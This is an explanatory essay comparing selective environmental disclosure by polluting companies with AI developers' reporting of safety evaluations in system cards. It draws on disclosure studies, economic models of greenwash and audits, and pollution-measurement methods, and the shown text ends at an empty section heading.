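# Where the comparison between selective environmental disclosure and AI safety claims breaks down

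## What greenwashing research found about scrutiny and selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means publishing true, favourable results while withholding unfavourable ones, so that overall performance looks better than it is. A manufacturer does this if it gives exact figures for its paper waste and office heating but leaves out the arsenic it releases into a river. Greenwashing is the wider practice of misleading people about environmental performance, whether through selective disclosure or through slogans, labels and pictures.

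Critics now suspect AI developers of safetywashing, the AI counterpart of greenwashing, which means presenting a company or a model as safer than the full evidence supports. Developers here are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. When a developer releases a model, it usually reports its evaluations and safeguards in a system card. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that people often use an earlier term, "model card", for the same kind of document. Many developers have also published a safety framework, which contains their own rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. Developers mostly choose the evaluations, run them and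 decide what goes into the card, so readers have little basis for judging what is missing.

Environmental researchers have studied selective disclosure for longer than AI researchers have, and they have found, encouragingly, that some companies leave out less of what matters when they are under scrutiny. Scrutiny here means attention from regulators, campaigners, journalists or researchers that could expose an omission and bring consequences for the company. Whether this finding helps people who want candid system cards depends on how strong the result is and what produced it.

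### Scoring a slanted report

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied 4,750 listed companies with headquarters in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007, when environmental reporting was spreading among large firms. An earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel, with the same title, explains the method at length and gives the size of each effect. The published abstract has the same sample, years and direction of results, but no effect sizes, so the sizes below come from the draft and may differ somewhat from those in the final article.

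Theory had supported opposite predictions about how selectively heavy polluters would disclose. Accounting researchers expected companies to volunteer only what helps their reputations, so the heaviest polluters would be the most selective because they have the most to hide. But heavy polluters also draw attention. For instance, oil companies with poor ratings for social responsibility got more press coverage when they had a spill. A company that expects reporters and campaigners to check its figures has more to fear from a misleading report than a company nobody watches.

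To find out which tendency is stronger, the researchers measured how slanted a report is using two ratios from Trucost, a firm that sells environmental data. The absolute disclosure ratio is the share of relevant indicators that a company reports, with each counted equally. Trucost tracks more than 700 indicators, such as water use and emissions of particular pollutants, and works out which are relevant to a company from the industries it operates in. An indicator counts as reported only if the company gives a worldwide quantity, so a company that admits to releasing arsenic without giving the tonnage gets no credit for it.

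The weighted disclosure ratio is the share of a company's total estimated damage that the reported indicators cover. Trucost puts a dollar value on the damage from each indicator, using industry data so that the estimate does not rest on what the company chooses to publish. The selective disclosure score is the difference between the two:

selective disclosure score = absolute disclosure ratio − weighted disclosure ratio

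Marquis and Toffel illustrate the score with a railway company whose activities produce 27 pollutants. Suppose the railway publishes figures for 22 of them. Its absolute ratio is 22/27, or 0.81, which makes it look very open. But suppose those 22 cause only 51% of its estimated damage, and the other 49% comes from the five it left out (which could be ammonia, nitrous oxide, methane and two groups of industrial chemicals). The weighted ratio is then 0.51, and the score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A positive score means the company favoured its less harmful indicators when disclosing.

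A company might have two relevant indicators, greenhouse gases that do $300,000 of damage a year and arsenic that does $700,000. If it reports only the greenhouse gases, it scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If it reports only the arsenic, it scores 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. It omits one of its two indicators in both cases, but the score is negative when it reports the more damaging one. At the extreme, a company that reported 99 of 100 indicators and omitted one that does 10,000 times the damage of any other would score 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

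A company that reports nothing scores 0, because both ratios are 0, and a company that reports everything also scores 0. The score therefore detects selective reporting but not a lack of reporting. On a similar scale, a developer that released a model with no system card would get the same score as one that published every result. This limitation mattered little within the study, since the results were nearly identical when the researchers excluded companies that reported nothing.

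### What went with less selective reporting

The average score was −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the typical company in the sample leaned, if anything, towards reporting its more damaging items. Greenhouse gases probably explain much of this. They cause most of the damage from industries such as steel and cement, so a steelmaker that reports only its greenhouse gases gets a low score. A "less selective" company has a lower score than others, which does not necessarily mean that its reports have gone from misleading to honest.

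The researchers then estimated a multilevel regression, a statistical model that allows for the fact that companies in one country resemble each other. It covers 15,037 company-years and takes account of industry, year, sales, profitability, reputation, national wealth, press freedom, corruption and several other things. These are the draft's estimates:

| Difference between companies | Change in score | In standard deviations of the score |
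|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage one standard deviation higher | −0.10 | −0.44 |
| Home country one standard deviation more globally connected | −0.105 | −0.46 |
| Shares listed on a foreign exchange | −0.027 | −0.12 |
| Share of foreign sales one standard deviation higher | −0.005 | −0.02 |
| Environmental NGOs per million people one standard deviation higher | +0.003 | no detectable effect |
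| Civil liberties and political rights one standard deviation stronger | +0.001 | no detectable effect |

The first row shows the main finding, that companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. Selective disclosure fell by nearly half a standard deviation for each standard deviation increase in damage. Because the damage scale is logarithmic, an increase of one standard deviation means roughly eight times the damage.

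Global connectedness, measured by an index of a country's trade, travel, communications and diplomatic ties, has an effect of about the same size. The proposed explanation is that executives in well-connected countries pick up international expectations about openness. This result is less secure than the one about damage, because it lost statistical significance when the researchers handled missing data by another method. They note, however, that the other method ignored the grouping of companies within countries.

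The results for foreign business are weaker. Marquis and Toffel describe companies without a foreign listing as nearly twice as selective as those with one, based on average predicted scores of −0.051 and −0.106 respectively. Both scores are negative, which indicates candid disclosure, so their ratio has no clear meaning and the coefficient in the table is a better guide. The evidence on foreign sales is weak because the estimate just misses the usual threshold for significance and 3,224 of the 4,750 companies had gaps in their foreign sales data.

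The bottom two rows are surprising because the theory is about scrutiny. Having more environmental campaign groups in a country, or stronger legal protection for people who speak up, made no detectable difference to companies in general. Both mattered only in combination with how much damage a company did. In a country with an average density of campaign groups, a company one standard deviation more damaging than another scored about 0.103 lower. Where the density was one standard deviation above average, the gap was about 0.119. The same increase in civil liberties widened the gap from 0.103 to 0.115, and in global connectedness from 0.102 to 0.120.

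### Why dirty companies might report more candidly

Marquis and colleagues explain the pattern by fear of exposure. A visibly dirty company expects people to check its report and find any convenient omissions, so it reports the damaging figures because an exposed omission would hurt its reputation more. That expectation is stronger where campaigners are numerous and free to speak. A clean company in the same country has little to fear because few campaigners will target it. A second process is the spread of norms. A company that lists its shares abroad has to meet financial reporting rules that auditors check and courts enforce, and its managers may carry the habit over into environmental reports that no law covers.

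The draft's practical advice is therefore that customers and investors should ask for independent checks mainly where the pressures are weak, because companies elsewhere already have reasons to be candid. A voluntary reporting programme could even exempt companies listed on strict exchanges from its verification rules.

The study is observational, so it can show only that scrutiny and candour are correlated. It also has no direct measure of the scrutiny each company faced, such as press stories or campaigns against it. Instead, it uses proxies: environmental damage for scrutiny at the company level, and features of the home country for scrutiny at the country level. The paper acknowledges that it could not observe motives, that a slanted report may come from inattention, and that a company may care more about opinion in its main markets than in the country where it has its head office.

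Part of the headline result could also be arithmetic. When a company's damage is very large, one or two items such as greenhouse gases may well make up most of it, and a company that reports those will get a strongly negative score whether or not it fears scrutiny. The regression compares companies within the same industry, which removes some of this effect but perhaps not all. The combined effects are better evidence for deterrence, because there is no obvious reason why campaign groups would change the arithmetic. These effects are modest, each making the link between damage and candour a tenth to a fifth steeper.

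Other research on climate reporting is less favourable to heavy emitters. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of studies that use software to analyse company reports, describes two that found heavier emitters disclosing more about climate, which fits the 2016 result. But it also describes work in which companies that disclosed more still reported mostly good news, and it takes this as a sign that companies use disclosure to calm controversy or improve their image. One team found that companies did not disclose more after announcing support for a set of climate reporting recommendations. Another found that banks, which are prominent companies, disclosed little about fossil fuels despite large investments in them. Companies that attract attention can therefore publish more while still leaving out the information people were concerned about.

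The choice of measure also matters. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that the correlation between two agencies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies is often below 0.60, compared with close to 0.99 for credit ratings. Trucost's method is less prone to this disagreement than most because it starts from pollution data and leaves less to an agency's judgment. But every score in the 2016 study still depends on one firm's view of which indicators are relevant and how much harm each one does.

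### How the comparison reached AI

People were comparing AI companies with greenwashers before system cards became routine. The word "machinewashing" dates from 2018, and the next year researchers at the MIT Media Lab used it in the Boston Globe to describe publicity about ethical AI that gave an impression of progress nobody could verify. Business ethicists later compared the two practices in detail and listed selective disclosure as a way of misleading by omission in both. They also noted differences. Greenwashing had drawn many public and private watchdogs, while AI had very few. An oil spill gets far more attention than a leak of private data. Software also changes with each update, which makes claims about it harder to check than claims about a factory.

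The term "safetywashing" has a separate history. Scholl (2022) proposed it by analogy with greenwashing in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Scholl's example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron ran cheaply and spent many millions advertising on television. Scholl inferred that as money and attention flow into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, more people gain by making their projects look more helpful to alignment than they are. A reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the term in 2018, so Scholl may have reinvented it. In *Beware safety-washing*, Vaintrob (2023) added misleading claims about the treatment of farm animals as another precedent. Vaintrob lists tactics such as adopting a convenient idea of safety or conflating safety with other qualities that people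 want from AI, and warns of a false sense of security.

Both posts mainly criticize companies for describing themselves too favorably, not for withholding test results. That complaint is broader and harder to prove. A company's emissions can be measured, but people who work on AI safety disagree about what a safe company would do, so an accusation of safetywashing can turn out to be a disagreement about method.

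Recent work on documentation comes closer to selective disclosure. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reason to present their systems favourably and may leave things out. Its definition of safetywashing, which it credits to Ren and colleagues (2024), is creating an appearance of safety by disclosing information or meeting formal metrics that do little for safety itself. It proposes outside checking and consistency between documents, since a slanted model card should be harder to maintain if it has to agree with the model's usage policy and licence. Outside checking fits the environmental evidence, but consistency seems a weaker safeguard because a developer that writes all three documents can leave the same thing out of each.

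*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a common format for published evaluation results, warns that developers may offer its completeness score as proof of good evaluation when the score measures only whether the documentation exists. This score resembles the absolute disclosure ratio, which counts the items a company discloses. In the environmental study, one company disclosed 22 of 27 items, and only the other ratio, which weights each item by its damage, showed that the company had not disclosed half of the damage.

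The similar term "AI washing" can cause confusion because it usually means misleading people about AI as a selling point. *AI-washing* (2025) applies it both to companies that exaggerate their use of AI and to companies that deny using it. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) says AI washing resembles greenwashing because outsiders struggle to verify technical claims in both cases. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge says a lot*, starts with a shoe company whose share price rose sevenfold after it vaguely announced a move into AI. Dhanorkar, who studies corporate sustainability, argues that AI lacks four things that eventually restrained greenwashing: common standards, rules on which effects are important enough that companies must report them, third-party verification, and enforcement. On enforcement, Dhanorkar argues that companies will keep making misleading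 claims as long as the gain exceeds the penalty times the chance of detection. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which regulators uncovered in 2015, cost the company more than $30 billion. Most of Dhanorkar's article is about hype around AI products rather than the safety of the most capable models, but the calculation applies to both.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed use of the environmental precedent in *Unmitigated?*. They describe how climate reporting developed from scattered voluntary statements, through systematic measurement and a common framework, to legal duties, and they place AI at the beginning of that process. They have some evidence that legal duties are worthwhile. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. They also examined public documents from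 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each one acknowledged. Among the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

This finding is only partly comparable with the environmental one, though it appears to be the reverse. Companies in the roles that experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it, whereas the dirtiest companies of 2004–2007 were more forthcoming about their worst pollutants. But acknowledging that a risk exists is different from publishing a bad test result, and a developer may work on misalignment without mentioning it in the documents that Saeri and colleagues collected. Several developers of the most capable models were also missing from the sample because they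 had no listed shares. For the same reason, they are not the kind of company that the 2016 study covered, and they are not subject to any discipline from a foreign stock exchange.

### What deterrence requires

People who apply the comparison to AI mostly start from the similarity in motive, since companies in both fields gain by looking better than they are. That similarity is easier to accept than a similarity in deterrents, because the threat of exposure would make the railway report its five missing pollutants only under several conditions. There must be a list of all 27 pollutants, because without one nobody can tell that 22 is incomplete. Someone outside the company must have an estimate of the missing pollutants that doesn't depend on the company's word. Someone must audit the report against such an estimate, and the railway must think this likely enough to worry about, a condition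 that economists have modelled formally. The penalty for discovery, in fines, lost customers or damaged reputation, must outweigh the gain from the omission, and the truth must come out while the company can still suffer for having hidden it. In the environmental study, Trucost supplied the list and the estimates, while Marquis and colleagues inferred the audit, the penalty and the moment of exposure from how companies behaved.

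## Why the threat of an audit deters omission

An old result in economics, called unravelling, implies that the railway with five missing pollutants should need no auditor, but it depends on conditions that rarely hold. If investors know that the railway has measured all 27 pollutants, they can treat every missing figure as a bad one, so the railway gains nothing by leaving any out. The name refers to the way a company loses its ability to withhold information one step at a time. The main formal model of greenwashing starts from one of the ways this argument fails.

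### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can print the exact number on the box, something vaguer, or nothing, but cannot lie, because a buyer can open the box later and prove the label false. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that an unlabeled box is empty.

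Working down from the top gives the same answer. A seller with 100 apples will certainly print the number, so an unlabelled box holds at most 99. A seller with 99 will therefore print the number too, and so on down to zero. Grossman showed that this reasoning holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the same buyers again, the kind of seller with the most to gain from misleading them.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal any of his data on a product but cannot misreport it. In equilibrium, where neither side would do better by behaving differently, buyers suspect that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he withholds nothing that matters to them. According to Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash* (2011), Milgrom and John Roberts concluded from such models in 1986 that an outsider facing a single informed company can get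 full disclosure by assuming the worst about whatever is missing.

Milgrom acknowledged that the argument requires a lot of the buyer, who must be able to check both the data and the salesman's statement that he has reported everything he knows. Milgrom also considered a version in which the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Someone reading an environmental report that could cover 700 indicators is in much the same position as that buyer.

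People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In laboratory experiments that Jin (2015) describes, a sender decided whether to show a piece of information to a receiver. Senders showed favourable information and withheld the rest. Receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen, at least until they had repeated feedback. Senders hid bad news because they expected receivers to be too trusting, and their expectations were accurate on average.

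### Two excuses for saying nothing

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even fully rational buyers cannot make sellers disclose everything if disclosure is costly. Suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that certifying a label costs as much as ten apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples will leave their boxes unlabelled. Buyers will value an unlabelled box at ten apples, the average for that group, and a seller with exactly 20 will do equally well with or without a label. Buyers still treat a missing label as a bad sign, but they no longer assume the box is empty.

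For a company, the cost of disclosure may be a certification fee or the help that a published figure gives to competitors. In the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, Zhu suggests that this cost may shrink over time, which lowers the standard that news must meet before a manager releases it. This might help explain why companies report some figures late.

A company can also stay silent if outsiders are unsure whether it has the information. This failure matters most for greenwashing, and the usual citation for it is Ronald Dye's 1985 paper *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose labels are free again, but only half of the sellers have counted their apples, and the rest cannot prove they haven't. An uncounted box holds 50 apples on average. Buyers cannot tell it from a box whose seller counted and disliked the result, so they offer the same price for both. That price settles at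 the value of about 41 apples, and any seller who has counted fewer than 41 stays silent and takes it. If nine in ten sellers have counted, the price falls to about 24. If all have counted, it falls to zero and Grossman's result holds again.

*Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin, 2003) applies the idea to share prices. In its model, a manager knows how some of a company's projects have turned out, but perhaps not all of them. The manager reports every success and no failures, which Shin calls sanitization. Investors know this and discount the shares, but they cannot assume that every missing result is a failure, because the manager may not know some of those results either.

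### Adding an auditor

Lyon and Maxwell took Shin's model and added someone who punishes omissions. They define greenwash as selective disclosure on social as well as environmental matters. One of their examples is a cruise line that advertised its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it. Another is a US government programme in which electric utilities voluntarily reported on their greenhouse gases. Between 1995 and 2003 the participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, which was legal because the programme let them report on individual successful projects and leave out their totals.

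They also noticed that campaigners tend to punish hypocrisy more than pollution. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists denounced BP, which advertised its work on climate change, and gave less attention to Exxon, which was loudly sceptical about climate change. The auditor in the model therefore penalizes a company for disclosing a success while hiding a failure, but not simply for performing badly.

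The model has one company with two activities. Each activity either succeeds, with probability r, and is worth u, or fails and is worth d. Investors know r, so it serves as the company's reputation. For each activity, there is a probability θ, the informed probability, that the manager knows the result by the time of the report. The manager can disclose any known result but cannot lie, and wants investors to value the company as highly as possible. All the results become public later.

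Investors count a known result at its true worth and an unknown one at its average. If they could see that the manager knew of s successes and f failures, they would value the company at:

value = us + df + (2 − s − f)(ru + (1 − r)d)

Setting u = 1, d = 0 and r = 0.6 makes an unknown result worth 0.6. With θ = 0.5, the manager can be in six positions:

| What the manager knows | Probability | Value if investors knew it too | What the manager reports |
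|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 0.09 | 2.0 | Both |
| One success | 0.30 | 1.6 | The success |
| One success and one failure | 0.12 | 1.0 | Depends on the penalty |
| Nothing | 0.25 | 1.2 | Nothing |
| One failure | 0.20 | 0.6 | Nothing |
| Two failures | 0.04 | 0.0 | Nothing |

The third row is the case where a manager is tempted to omit a failure. The manager knows of one success and one failure, but can report only the success and hope that investors mistake the company for one in the second row, which is worth 1.6.

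When a company reports one success and says nothing about its other activity, an activist investigates. With probability α, the activist gets proof of a hidden failure and imposes a penalty of P, so the expected penalty for an omission is αP. Lyon and Maxwell use α for the combined probability of deciding to audit, finding the failure and successfully imposing the penalty. Because all of these steps have to happen, α tends to be small. If α is 0.1, for example, P has to be 5 to produce an expected penalty of 0.5, and 5 is five times the difference in value between a success and a failure.

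The auditor doesn't change what the manager does in the bottom two rows. A manager who knows only of failures can stay silent without risk, since there is no boast to expose. In this example that happens 24% of the time, twice as often as the tempting case. Even a perfect deterrent against greenwash would leave those failures hidden until they became public on their own.

### How large the penalty has to be

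How much a company gains by hiding a failure depends on what investors expect. If they trust companies to disclose in full, they assume that a company reporting one success has nothing else to disclose, and they pay 1.6. They would have paid 1.0 if the company had also reported the failure, so it gains 0.6 by omitting it, which equals r when u is 1 and d is 0.

If investors expect omission, they are more careful. They know that some of the companies reporting one success have nothing else to report (probability 0.30) and others are hiding a failure (probability 0.12). The average value across both groups is (0.30 × 1.6 + 0.12 × 1.0) / 0.42, or about 1.43, so hiding the failure now gains only 0.43. The general formula, with u = 1 and d = 0, is:

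gain from an expected omission = r(1 − θ) / (1 − rθ)

With θ = 0.9, the gain drops to 0.13. Most managers then know both results, so a company that reports only one success is far more likely to be hiding a failure (0.39) than not to know its second result (0.11).

These gains divide the possible penalties into three ranges. For a company with θ = 0.5, omission is profitable whenever the expected penalty is below 0.43, even though investors expect the omission, so the company always omits. Above 0.6, omission is unprofitable even when investors trust the company completely, so the company discloses in full.

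When the expected penalty is between 0.43 and 0.6, the company can't settle on always hiding failures or always disclosing them. If investors trusted it, it would start hiding failures. If they expected it to hide every failure, they would pay a lower price, and the company would do better by disclosing. It therefore hides failures some of the time. At an expected penalty of 0.5, it does so in half of the tempting cases. Investors then value a report of one success at 1.5, which leaves the company with 1.0 after the penalty, the same as it would have got by disclosing the failure. At the same penalty, a company with θ = 0.9 hides the failure only about 6% of the time.

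The ranges agree with Lyon and Maxwell's central theorem, Proposition 1, which holds the penalty fixed and sorts companies by r. The theorem also requires full disclosure to be better for the company than saying nothing, not just better than omission, so r must be below 1/(2 − θ). This limit is about 0.67 when θ is 0.5 and 0.91 when θ is 0.9, so a company with r = 0.6 meets the condition in both cases.

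As θ approaches 1, any expected penalty, however small, becomes enough to deter omission, because a company that everyone knows to be fully informed cannot plead ignorance. This is why Lyon and Maxwell want governments to encourage environmental management systems, the internal procedures that companies use to measure and control their effects on the environment. Such a system raises θ, so they argue that it would make audits more effective even if it did nothing to reduce pollution.

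But managers have little reason to want it. In the model, being better informed doesn't raise a company's value at the outset, and if a failure turns up later, its manager would prefer investors to think nobody had measured it. Lyon and Maxwell cite Magali Delmas's finding that many US companies declined to adopt a standard system because they wanted to limit public access to internal information about their environmental performance.

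Tougher enforcement may make this reluctance worse. Dahm, González and Porteiro modelled an agency that spends money to detect whether a firm has held back information and fines it if so. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also leads the firm to look for less information. Lyon and Maxwell treat θ as fixed, so their thresholds don't account for this response. A penalty that works in their model might be less effective if companies can choose not to run the test.

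### When pressure produces silence

Some companies respond to a higher penalty by reporting less. Suppose a company has a better reputation, r = 0.8, and the same informed probability of 0.5. Investors value it at 1.6 before any report. If its manager knows of one success and one failure, full disclosure would cut that value to 1.0. Silence carries no penalty and would give a value of about 1.27 if investors expect such companies to stay silent, because they would attribute much of the silence to results that haven't come in yet.

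This company reports its success and omits its failure until the expected penalty passes 0.53. It then reports neither, so investors learn less than before. Raising the penalty further doesn't change this.

The expected penalties at which companies change their behaviour are as follows:

| Reputation (r) | Informed probability (θ) | Always hides the failure | Sometimes hides it | Never hides it behind a success |
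|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Below 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.60, otherwise discloses in full | Above 0.60, discloses in full |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Below 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.60, otherwise discloses in full | Above 0.60, discloses in full |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.53, otherwise says nothing | Above 0.53, says nothing |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | Below 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.80, otherwise discloses in full | Above 0.80, discloses in full |

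The last two rows differ only in θ. A reputable company that investors believe is well informed cannot pass off its silence as ignorance, so strong pressure makes it candid. Lyon and Maxwell call the companies that go quiet "uninformed greens" and those that open up "informed browns". The same limit as before, 1/(2 − θ), separates the two groups. Because this limit is never below one half, a company that is more likely to fail than to succeed always belongs to the group that opens up. Lyon and Maxwell advise campaigners to choose their targets with this in mind.

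The evidence is better for brown firms. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study of an investor campaign for carbon reporting, which found that shareholder resolutions did more to prompt disclosure from companies in sensitive industries, such as oil and utilities, than from others. They also cite work which found that major oil companies, on average, doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental matters after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. The later cross-country finding that heavy polluters disclosed less selectively is consistent with this. None of this evidence separates the fear of an audit from other reasons to disclose more after a disaster.

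For green firms, the evidence is mostly anecdotes and parallels from other fields. In one set of interviews, corporate social responsibility managers said they avoided promoting their good works because people might find it self-serving. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the highest-rated restaurants did not display their hygiene ratings. These cases confirm that strong performers sometimes keep quiet, though fear of an audit is not the reason.

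In two other models, punishment can also reduce disclosure, through different mechanisms. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied a seller who must compensate buyers if they later discover that the seller withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages rise or as detection becomes more likely.

Dye sets out the mechanism in a 2015 draft, in which damages are proportional to the buyer's overpayment. If the seller has a 30% chance of being caught and would then owe twice the overpayment, the expected cost is 60% of the overpayment, so withholding is still profitable. Buyers will also pay more for an asset that comes with a possible claim for compensation, and the higher price makes withholding more attractive. This result depends on the buyer receiving the damages and on the damages being smaller when the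 deception is smaller. A fixed fine paid to the state would not raise the price in this way.

In *No news is good news* (2016), the risk of lawsuits pushes managers to release bad news early. Investors therefore take silence as a mildly good sign, and a manager with good news may stay silent to avoid the cost of announcing it, unless the market is badly undervaluing the company. Silence does less harm here than in Lyon and Maxwell's model because investors can infer something true from it. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a silent reputable company looks the same as companies that know nothing or know only of failures.

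### Why the audit cannot wait for the outcome

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, it would not work to wait until all the results are public and then punish any company whose report left out a failure. The final results show how many failures there were, but not which ones the manager knew about when writing the report.

Suppose the company with r = 0.6 and θ = 0.5 reported one success, and its other activity later proves to be a failure. The probability that the manager knew of the failure and hid it is 0.12. The probability that the manager knew only of the success (0.30) and the other activity then failed (0.4) is also 0.12. The odds that the company hid anything are therefore even, although every manager in this example who knew of a failure hid it. In general, the probability that such a company knew of the failure is θ. A bad outcome is therefore much weaker evidence against a company that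 may not have run the test than against one that certainly did.

A penalty for the failure itself would give companies no reason to report it, because the penalty would fall just as heavily on those that had reported candidly. To deter omission, someone has to establish what the company knew when it reported, and Lyon and Maxwell conclude that this takes an independent audit in the same period. A later investigator with dated internal records might also be able to establish this, though their model does not include that possibility. The investigator would still be auditing the company's knowledge, and would need records that the company had kept and could not alter.

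### The same terms for an AI developer

The model carries over to AI if a developer's evaluations take the place of the company's two activities, and the system card takes the place of its environmental report:

| Term | In the greenwash model | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Part of the business with an environmental impact | A danger or safeguard that an evaluation can test |
| u | Value of a success | Value to the developer of a reassuring result |
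| d | Value of a failure | Value to the developer of a worrying result |
| r | Chance that an activity succeeds, which investors know | Chance of a reassuring result, as outsiders judge it from the developer's reputation |
| θ | Chance that the manager knows a result when reporting | Chance that the developer has run the evaluation and knows the result when it publishes the system card |
| α | Chance that an activist proves and punishes an omission | Chance that a regulator, outside evaluator, journalist or employee exposes an omission and the developer suffers for it |
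| P | Cost of a boycott or hostile campaign | Cost of fines, lost customers, lost trust or new restrictions |
| Final period | All environmental results become public | The model's actual dangers and the quality of its safeguards become public |

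## How pollution is measured without the polluter's word

The auditor in Lyon and Maxwell's greenwash model has to discover a failure that the company has not reported. This is possible for many pollutants because they leave the factory. Benzene that drifts over a refinery's fence is the same substance on both sides, so a neighbour with the right sampling tube can measure it without the refinery's help. But this advantage is easy to overrate, because the best-known study of greenwashing did not use measured pollution, and in one of the worst US cases of industrial contamination, outsiders did not know which chemical to look for.

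### Instruments at the fence, in orbit and on the road

Since 2018, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required oil refineries to hang sampling tubes around their boundaries and have a laboratory test them for benzene, which causes leukaemia. For each two-week period, the refinery subtracts the lowest reading from the highest, which removes most of the benzene that blew in from elsewhere. If the difference averages more than 9 micrograms per cubic metre over a year, the refinery must find and fix the source. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, used the public data to report in 2020 that ten refineries had exceeded this level. The refineries run these monitors themselves, and an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that it matters who pays the person taking the sample. But anyone who distrusts a refinery's readings can check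 them by hanging a tube on the public side of the fence.

Satellites can detect methane because it absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light. An instrument in orbit measures sunlight reflected from the ground, and researchers work out how much methane the light has passed through. They then use wind data to calculate how fast the gas must be escaping to produce that amount. In 2020, a team led by Yuzhong Zhang applied this method to eleven months of readings from a European satellite and estimated that 3.7% of the gas extracted in the Permian Basin, the largest oil-producing region in the United States, was escaping. That was more than twice what inventory-based estimates implied.

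Aircraft surveys have found an even larger gap. Evan Sherwin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that, based on nearly a million site measurements across six US regions, emissions were about 3% of gas production, roughly three times the government's national estimate. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites released at least half of the methane from wells. Official inventories rely heavily on average leak rates for each type of equipment, which can easily miss a few very large leaks. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that global methane emissions from energy were about 80% higher than governments had reported to the United Nations.

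These checks have limits. An instrument that covers a whole basin usually can't show which company's well is leaking, while one with fine enough resolution to pick out a single site detects only the larger plumes, and only if it passes over at the right time. Satellites can also fail, as MethaneSAT did in June 2025, about 15 months after launch. The Environmental Defense Fund had built it to measure both whole basins and the sources within them. Other satellites remain in orbit, including those of the Canadian company GHGSat.

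Outsiders can obtain a car and measure its emissions themselves. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on Californian roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that expected clean results it could show to European regulators. The engineers put a portable analyser in the back of each car and connected it to the exhaust pipe. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Yet both Volkswagens passed the official test on rollers in a state laboratory.

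For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed the road-test results on technical faults. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models, it admitted that its software recognized the official test and turned the pollution controls down at other times. The road tests had measured the cars' emissions but had not established what the company knew. They also came years after Volkswagen began selling such cars in the United States, with the 2009 model year, although anyone with a portable analyser could have discovered the problem sooner.

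### Damage estimated from sales

None of these instruments supplied the damage figures in the 2016 study of greenwashing. Marquis and Toffel explain in their draft how Trucost, the environmental data firm, estimated them:

1. Trucost divided each company's annual revenue among 464 industries, using a financial database, the company's reports and filings, and feedback from the company.
2. It used the revenue from each industry to estimate how many tons of each pollutant the company released and how many tons of each resource it consumed.
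3. It multiplied each tonnage by the cost to society of one ton, taken from academic research, and added up the results. A ton of greenhouse gas, for example, cost $31.

Suppose a company has $100 million in sales in an industry that typically emits 2,000 tons of greenhouse gases per $1 million of sales. This method would put its emissions at 200,000 tons and the damage at $6.2 million. A competitor with the same sales would get the same estimate even if its plant burned half as much fuel.

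The typical figures also come partly from polluters. Trucost derived them from models of trade between industries and from official databases in six countries, including the US Toxics Release Inventory, for which factories calculate and file their own numbers. The estimate for a company therefore depends partly on what similar companies have told governments, though little on what the company itself reports.

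The study's regression already controlled for a company's sales and broad industry, so most of the remaining differences in estimated damage probably come from the narrower lines of business it is in. The study is therefore good evidence that companies in dirtier lines of business reported less selectively, but weak evidence about companies that are dirtier than their direct competitors. Those companies have more to hide, because the public doesn't already assume the worst of them. The selective disclosure score also can't detect a false figure, because it records only which items a company reported.

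### Two sets of figures from the same utilities

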